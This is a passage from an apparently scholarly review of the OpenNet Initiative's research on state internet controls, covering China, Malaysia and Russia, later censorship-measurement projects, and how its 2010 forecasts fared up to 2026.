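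IDRC also published *Access Contested* (2012) jointly with MIT Press. The Citizen Lab announced the book's launch for December 2011, and library catalogues date it either 2011 or 2012. It has ten thematic chapters and profiles of ten countries: Bangladesh, Burma, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Asian scholars wrote some of the thematic chapters about their own countries, such as Pirongrong Ramasoota on Thailand after the 2006 coup. Other chapters cover attacks on exiled and independent Burmese media, DDoS attacks across Asia, and the duties of internet companies.

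ONI's ratings again varied widely across the region. China's filtering remained among the most pervasive in the world. In the Southeast Asian results reproduced by the Thai news site Prachatai, political filtering was pervasive in Burma and selective in Indonesia, while ONI found no evidence of it in Malaysia or Singapore. Filtering in China, Burma and Malaysia had changed little since the 2006 survey. These countries therefore provided little evidence so far that newer controls would gradually replace block lists, as had been forecast. China added new controls while keeping its old ones, and Malaysia, which had never had a national filter, adopted new ones.

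### China and the dispute with Google

The OpenNet Initiative's *China* describes a government that tightened its control of the internet in each crisis. In July 2009 riots between Uighur and Han residents of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least 197 people. The authorities blocked Facebook and Twitter nationwide and cut off all internet and telephone access in Xinjiang. They slowly restored telephone service and 31 state-sponsored websites, but the region had no real internet access for ten months.

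ONI classes the internet cutoff in Urumqi as just-in-time filtering, though it was done openly and lasted for most of a year after the riot. Chinese officials said they had cut connections "to quench the riot quickly".

Google's dispute with the Chinese government began with an earlier compromise. At first Google did not censor its results for Chinese users, but the state's filters on the main network lines blocked what the government disliked. In January 2006 the company launched Google.cn, a Chinese search engine that it censored itself. The OpenNet Initiative's *Google China* notes that, unlike Yahoo and Microsoft at the time, Google told users when it had removed results. Google also gave them a link to the uncensored Google.com.

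On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring, after finding that attackers had targeted its infrastructure and the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. A week later Foreign Ministry spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu replied that China's internet was open and that Google had to obey Chinese law like any other company. *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google* (2010), from the CECC, a US government commission on China, quotes the reply. Other officials said that Google was acting for financial reasons, because it could not catch up with its Chinese rival Baidu.

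Talks failed, and in March Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Users then reported intermittent blocks on both addresses. By June the government had made clear that it would not accept the automatic redirection, and Google needed to renew its operating licence. Google replaced the redirection with a link that users had to click, and it got the licence on 30 June.

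Google no longer censored its search results itself, but the state still filtered its Hong Kong pages for readers in mainland China. Baidu had 75 percent of the search market to Google's 19 percent, so most Chinese searches were unaffected. ONI doubted that Google's decision had made Chinese users any freer and thought its main effect was to draw international attention to censorship and targeted hacking. Deibert and Rohozinski had called the announcement a "watershed moment" but left open whether other companies would follow.

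The Chinese government sometimes had to retreat. In 2009 it ordered manufacturers to install a filtering program called Green Dam on every new computer, supposedly to protect children from pornography. ONI and StopBadware, a group that studies malicious software, found that the program blocked pornography poorly and also blocked political and religious material. The ministry in charge then delayed the plan and made the program optional. Many manufacturers had also resisted the plan, so ONI's test may not have been decisive. The government soon ordered internet providers to install a similar package, Blue Dam, which moved the filter from the user's computer to the provider.

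Chinese internet users also put pressure on officials by exposing corruption online, and some senior officials lost their posts as a result. Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that Liu Xiaobo and others signed, circulated by email and had gathered 10,000 signatures by 2010. This activity gave the party a reason to watch online opinion closely as well as suppress it, though the filters stayed in place.

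### Malaysia's political bloggers

Malaysia promised in 1998 not to censor the internet, because it wanted foreign technology companies to invest, and it wrote the promise into its communications law. But newspapers and broadcasters needed government licences, and parties in the governing coalition, Barisan Nasional, owned large stakes in the main daily newspapers. Critics of the government therefore moved online and built a lively network of political blogs. Vee Vian Thien's chapter in the book covers these bloggers, and the OpenNet Initiative's *Malaysia* gives the wider history.

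In Malaysia's 2008 election, Barisan Nasional lost the two-thirds majority in parliament that it needed to amend the constitution. The opposition reportedly had more than 7,500 websites and blogs, while the coalition had three websites. The next year the government invited bids to build a national filter, citing pornography and bloggers who inflamed racial feeling. After protests at home and abroad, it dropped the plan in less than a week. It had already dropped a scheme to register political bloggers.

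The authorities instead went after individual writers, in three ways:

- They used security laws. In 2007 police detained Nathaniel Tan under the Official Secrets Act over an anonymous comment that someone else had left on his blog. In 2008 they detained Raja Petra Kamarudin, editor of the blog *Malaysia Today*, who later fled the country.
- Powerful people and companies sued for defamation. The *New Straits Times*, a newspaper in which the governing coalition had a large stake, sued two prominent bloggers in 2007.
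- The communications regulator opened investigations, which rose from ten in 2005 to 133 in 2010. After the news site Malaysiakini published videos of protesters stamping on a cow's head to oppose a Hindu temple, the regulator questioned its staff for eight hours.

ONI tested two Malaysian providers in September and October 2010 and found no filtering. By ONI's original measure, Malaysia looked as free as it had in 2006.

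ONI treats the 2008 election as the turning point, but the pressure seems to have begun earlier. ONI dates both the first detention and the first defamation suit to 2007, when activists used blogs to organise five large rallies. The election result probably sped up a campaign that was already under way. ONI also suggests that Malaysia's leaders had learned from China that they could control online content without frightening off investors, though it offers no direct evidence of this.

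The evidence for covert action is weaker. *Malaysia Today* suffered repeated DDoS attacks in 2009 and 2010, one immediately after Raja Petra released documents about corruption in the federal government. ONI infers from this timing that government monitoring was pervasive, but admits that this is unconfirmed. Opponents also accused coalition supporters, known as "cybertroopers", of running smear campaigns in by-elections. The opposition did not always defend free speech either. One state government it controlled reported a blogger to the regulator for writing that the state had paid for pensioners' benefits with gambling money.

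### The "Digital Curtain"

Rohozinski gave his clearest solo account of the argument on 15 July 2011 to the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors human rights in the OSCE countries. His *Statement for the Record* (2011) takes its central image from Winston Churchill's 1946 "Iron Curtain" speech. Rohozinski told the commission that a "Digital Curtain" was descending across the world. He said that just over half of all internet users lived under some form of online restriction, and that more than 45 states had adopted measures similar to China's firewall since 2003.

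That comparison is loose. In *Liberation vs. Control*, Rohozinski and Deibert had counted "many democracies" among the more than forty countries that filtered the internet, and blocking child pornography is far more limited than China's filtering. His description of the former Soviet Union as a "petri dish" for newer controls is better supported.

Rohozinski also told his American audience that the West was complicit. Repressive governments borrowed Western governments' language about terrorism and cybersecurity and applied it to dissidents. Measures to identify users could help police catch a hacker or help a security service find a journalist. Copyright enforcement and demands that telecommunications companies "clean" their networks let governments hand policing to private firms.

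He made four recommendations:

- The United States and its allies should resist calls at the United Nations to end the arrangement under which companies and civil society help govern the internet alongside states.
- They should treat restrictions on content as a trade issue, through bilateral agreements and the World Trade Organization, with sanctions for countries that impose them.
- Washington should make access to an uncensored internet a condition of preferential trade terms and development aid.
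- Election observers should check whether voters can reach political content online, as they already check voting and freedom of assembly.

The last proposal follows most directly from ONI's research. Observers in Kyrgyzstan or Belarus could have recorded which sites failed during the campaign, even if they could not prove who was responsible. The proposals on trade and aid would need a definition of "uncensored", because several of America's allies filtered some content themselves.

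Rohozinski also suggested that groups such as Anonymous, which attacked websites as a form of protest, might provide "necessary friction" in defence of open information. He asked whether flooding an employer's website during a labour dispute differed from picketing, but left the question open. The question is awkward for a theory that lists the same technique among the tools of repression. His four recommendations also do little about the complicity he had described. They concern how the United States should deal with other countries or international bodies, and none would require it to change its own security or copyright policy.

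## Reception and the test of later events, 2008–2026

Reviewers valued the first two books mainly as works of reference. Gary McGath, who reviewed Deibert and colleagues' *Access Denied* in 2008, thought it very good on facts and much weaker on ideas. He objected most to Deibert and Rohozinski's definition of civic networks as "progressive" movements for peace, the environment and social justice, which he thought grouped everyone outside the political left with radicals and criminals. He overstated the problem, since the chapter counts all three of its groups as civil society, but the definition leaves no obvious place for a conservative religious charity.

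McGath also found a mistake in the chapter on international law. It credits the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a "broad unquibbling guarantee" of free expression, even though it quotes the article that obliges states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred. He opposed Zittrain and Palfrey's idea of turning a voluntary code of ethics for internet companies into law, because loose wording that is acceptable in a guideline would be hazardous in a legal duty.

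In a 2011 review for the journal *The Electronic Library*, D. Mason called Deibert and colleagues' second volume an "essential reference source" and raised no objections.

### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer published the most detailed criticism of *Access Controlled* in a June 2010 review for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government regulation of technology. He called the book indispensable and found its description of three generations of internet controls useful, but he thought the contributors were too gloomy.

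Thierer's main argument was that as the young internet gained users and traffic, states would need ever more censors and surveillance officers. They could pass the work to private companies, but the companies would resent it and their costs would rise with the volume. Citizens also had better tools for evading control and knew more about their governments than ever. He argued that a dissident in China or Iran had a better chance of reaching an audience than one in Cold War Eastern Europe had. He considered the objection that censors' tools would improve too and that harsh enough penalties would make companies comply, but did not believe it would hold in the long run. He expected an "access-sorta-controlled-but-with-lots-of-holes-in-it" world.

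Deibert and Rohozinski had already answered this objection in the book. They agreed that filters leak, but the later-generation controls they described do not depend on blocking. In their essay for Index on Censorship, they wrote that legal threats can do more than filtering to keep damaging information from appearing. Thierer's point about volume still applies to surveillance, though, because people or software must analyse the traffic.

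Later evidence is mixed. A study of Azerbaijan in Caucasus Edition (2011) found that frequent internet users became significantly less supportive of protest after the government's campaign against online activists. But *Illusion of control*, which covers 21 authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2015, found that internet use increased hostility to the regime and that strict controls did not weaken this effect. Its interviews with 41 activists, protesters and journalists in Malaysia describe how the internet gave critics a platform under Barisan Nasional, whose rule ended in 2018. The wider study supports Thierer's view. The Azerbaijani result may also have another explanation, since people who have watched a crackdown may become more guarded with interviewers.

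Thierer had two smaller complaints. The editors had dropped the first book's chapter on filtering technology, whose diagrams he used to recommend to students and journalists to start with, and had barely mentioned Herdict, a project that collected users' reports of sites they could not open. The missing chapter matters more, because a reader who doesn't know how blocking works can't easily judge whether a site's failure to load was deliberate.

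### The generations in later scholarship

Scholars of the former Soviet Union could use the scheme with little change. In *Equivocation and Internet Freedom in Azerbaijan*, Pearce applied it to a government that filtered only sporadically, mostly before elections, and otherwise relied on hostile media coverage of the internet, monitoring and arrests. Because filtering was rare, officials could claim that the country had internet freedom. Pearce counts arrests as both second- and third-generation controls, so the categories overlap even in a case that suits them well. The Open Technology Fund's *Match Made in Heaven* later described how Azerbaijan had left this "middle path" and made information controls the norm.

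Deibert returned to the scheme in the *Journal of Democracy* with *Authoritarianism Goes Global: Cyberspace Under Siege* (2015), whose abstract refers to "at least three generations" of controls. The wording allows for more, but neither the abstract nor Citizen Lab's summary of the article names a fourth. The abstract gives more prominence to covert and offensive techniques, including targeted malware and campaigns to co-opt social media. Geybullayeva (2022) applied the generations to Turkey and described the first as "defensive", a label that distinguishes controls by their posture towards opponents as well as by whether they deny access.

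Other researchers preferred to start again:

- Maréchal (2017), in *Networked Authoritarianism and the Geopolitics of Information*, sorted Russian controls under three headings from Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedom: obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights.
- The review essay *How Dictators Control the Internet* asks whether a government interferes with the network's infrastructure, the traffic or the content.
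- Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, look for bottlenecks in the production or delivery of content where a censor can act efficiently on a large scale.
- Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, places old and new instruments on one map.

Sorting by network layer keeps permanent and crisis blocks together, which the 2010 scheme did not. But it loses sight of a government's wish to hide its involvement, which the generations captured best, and it has no natural place for a slander law. Talgatova describes a tactic that is hard to fit into any tidy classification. Governments can bury a story under distracting or friendly material, often through proxies and influencers, without removing anything or making an official statement. This is close to what Deibert and Rohozinski meant by a third-generation information campaign.

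Statistical studies have tested only parts of the scheme. *Internet Filtering in Authoritarian Regimes* (2017), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, discusses one that used ONI's ratings to look for the causes of filtering in 34 autocracies. Those ratings measure only first-generation controls, so a low score could mean either that a government is tolerant or that it prefers other methods.

### Measurement after ONI

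The OpenNet Initiative (ONI) closed on 18 December 2014. Its *Looking Forward* (2014) explained only that the partners were now pursuing related work separately, jointly and with others, and that the field needed new tools, methods and partnerships. ONI promised to keep its data online. Three days before the closure, Gasser, Zittrain and colleagues had published *Internet Monitor 2014*, a report from the Berkman Center's own project.

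Gill, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Web Censorship Worldwide*, re-analysed five years of ONI tests from 77 countries and found blocking that ONI had missed. Their work also showed why the field needed new tools. ONI's software had seldom recorded individual packets, so they had to infer how each block worked and could not identify blocks on IP addresses at all. ONI had also tested mostly around elections, protests and anniversaries, which makes trends hard to measure. In Yemen, they found that the government openly showed blockpages for pornography but covertly broke connections to political sites, which made the political filtering easier to deny.

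Later projects continued ONI's work. *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* (Clark, Faris and colleagues, 2017), a study for Internet Monitor, followed ONI's method and found filtering in 26 of 45 countries. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which began in 2012 under the Tor Project, gives volunteers software that tests websites, messaging apps and circumvention tools, including Psiphon. By June 2023 it had analysed nearly 1.5 billion network connections.

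The third project, ICLab, mostly sends its tests through commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), services that route traffic through a server elsewhere. This spares local volunteers the risk that ONI's testers ran. Niaki, Cho and colleagues report in *ICLab* (2019) that the project had run continuously since late 2016 and saved complete packet logs, much as the Light Blue Touchpaper contributor had wanted after the Belarusian election. In 2017 and 2018 it observed blocking of 3,602 web addresses in 60 countries. It can detect blockpages, tampering with domain names and forged packets that break a connection. However, it tests only websites, and its servers are in data centres, where providers may censor less than they do on home connections. Only eight of the 62 countries it covered counted as "not free", because testing in other such countries was often too dangerous.

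Continuous testing is much more likely to catch a just-in-time block than ONI's occasional visits were. None of these tests can detect a private phone call to an editor, the monitoring of a user's email or a payment to a commenter. Self-censorship, which Clark and colleagues describe as the ultimate goal of pursuing authors, is also very hard to document. DDoS attacks are still hard to attribute, since a packet log may show how a connection failed but not who paid for the attack.

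### Russia after 2011

In 2010 Russia was the leading example of a state that controlled its internet without a national filter. Maréchal dates the change in policy to 2011, when Russians used social media to organise protests over the parliamentary election. A new internet law, ostensibly to protect children, took effect on 1 November 2012 (Kerr 2014).

By 2016 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, could block calls for unauthorised protests and "extremist" material without a court order. According to Maréchal, it kept a secret blacklist, and providers that let a forbidden page through risked fines or the loss of their licences. This gave them good reason to block too much. From 2014 anyone whose page had more than 3,000 views a day also had to register with the government. *Access Controlled* had reported that Russia was considering a rule of this kind. The blocking added a first-generation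 filter to the newer controls Russia already had. Clark and colleagues rated Russia's political filtering substantial in 2017, whereas ONI's limited tests in 2006 had found none.

*Digital Authoritarianism in the Making* (Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani, 2025) describes Russian providers that evaded the rules by running two sub-networks and putting the compulsory surveillance equipment on only one. Foreign sanctions also kept the government from getting all the hardware it needed. Control was incomplete, as Thierer had expected, but the government still increased it. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, OONI confirmed that most Russian providers had started blocking the BBC, Deutsche Welle and independent Russian outlets such as Meduza and TV Rain.

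Russia's latest measures go beyond blacklists. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026*, reports that in September 2025 Russia introduced a register of "socially significant services" that providers should keep available during shutdowns. The register includes state media, the social networks VK and Odnoklassniki, and the state-owned messenger Max. A law of February 2026 lets the FSB shut down connections once the president issues a decree. In March, mobile internet was restricted in Moscow for 19 days. Officials said that restrictions begun in parts of Ulyanovsk Oblast in November 2025 would last until the end of the war.

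In March 2026 the authorities reportedly told providers to bar VPN users. The permitted list has not worked reliably. During the shutdowns around Victory Day in May, people reported that even listed sites would not open.

### The forecasts of 2010

| Forecast | Record to 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering would become rarer | Most states known for filtering kept it, and Russia built a national system | Wrong |
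| Later-generation controls would spread beyond the CIS | Shutdowns, legal pressure and manipulation of online debate occur in many regions | Right, though some began elsewhere before 2010 |
| National cyberzones would grow | Iran and Russia can keep approved services running while cutting off others | Right for a few states |
| China's filtering might not last | China remains among the most restrictive countries | Wrong so far |

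Deibert and Rohozinski were partly right about why filtering would become harder. As websites adopted encryption, censors could still see which site a person visited but no longer which page. Clark and colleagues explain that governments then had to block a whole platform or allow all of it. Iran opened all of Wikipedia and Saudi Arabia opened all of Twitter, but in 2017 Turkey blocked Wikipedia and Egypt blocked the publishing site Medium. Other governments cut internet connections altogether, and India had 20 recorded shutdowns in the first half of 2017. Their forecast failed because many governments accepted the damage that broader blocks and shutdowns cause.

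ONI's narrower forecast, that overt filtering was unlikely to spread across the CIS, proved wrong in Russia, the largest member. In Kyrgyzstan, President Japarov ordered all providers to send their international traffic through one state company, ElKat, from August 2025. Attackers had flooded ElKat (then usually spelt ElCat) with traffic in 2005, and the government had nationalised it the month before. Such a gateway lets a government filter or watch a whole country's traffic from one place.

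The evidence for the **spread of later-generation controls** is much stronger. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* found that, of its 21 indicators, the one for manipulation of online information had worsened most consistently over 15 years. The methods include paid commenters posing as ordinary users, imitation news sites and AI-generated content. Kenya cut internet connections for about seven hours during tax protests in June 2024. But these controls did not all originate in the CIS. Nepal had cut its international connections in February 2005, and China had its "50 cent" commenters before *Access Controlled* appeared. The categories are also so broad that almost any new pressure on online speech would count as support for the forecast.

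In its 2026 edition, Freedom House reported a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline, with conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in eight. The previous edition covered 72 countries and found conditions worse in 27 and better in 17. Because the sample shrank, comparing the counts from the two editions is a poor way to judge whether the decline is speeding up.

Deibert and Rohozinski had also feared that democracies' measures to protect children would set a precedent for repressive governments. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and by June 2026 ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Turkey's parliament passed a bill in April that would tie social media accounts to a state identity system, but it had not received final approval by the end of May. Chinese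 officials now also cite child protection to justify controls, but China had required real-name registration since at least 2012 and had little need of the precedent. Australia's experience also partly supports Thierer. Platforms had removed about 5 million accounts by March 2026, yet in one early survey 85 percent of under-16s said they still used social media.

Iran is the clearest case of a national cyberzone. Vesteinsson reports that the government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days during protests in January 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, the government cut most people off for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that *Freedom on the Net* has recorded. By May, providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages that reached the global internet, at five times the usual price and only to customers who consented to surveillance. The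 authorities also jammed Starlink satellite signals. In 2010 Deibert and Rohozinski had expected economic costs to discourage heavy filtering. Iran's tiered system spares the elite some of those costs, which gives the people best placed to object less reason to do so.

In **China** the internet did become central to popular culture, as they had predicted, but mostly through Chinese platforms. Clark and colleagues single out China's success in keeping users on home-grown services, which made it easier to block foreign ones. In 2019 OONI found that China had extended its block on Wikipedia to every language edition. In 2026 Freedom House still ranked the country among the world's worst environments for internet freedom, alongside Iran and Myanmar.
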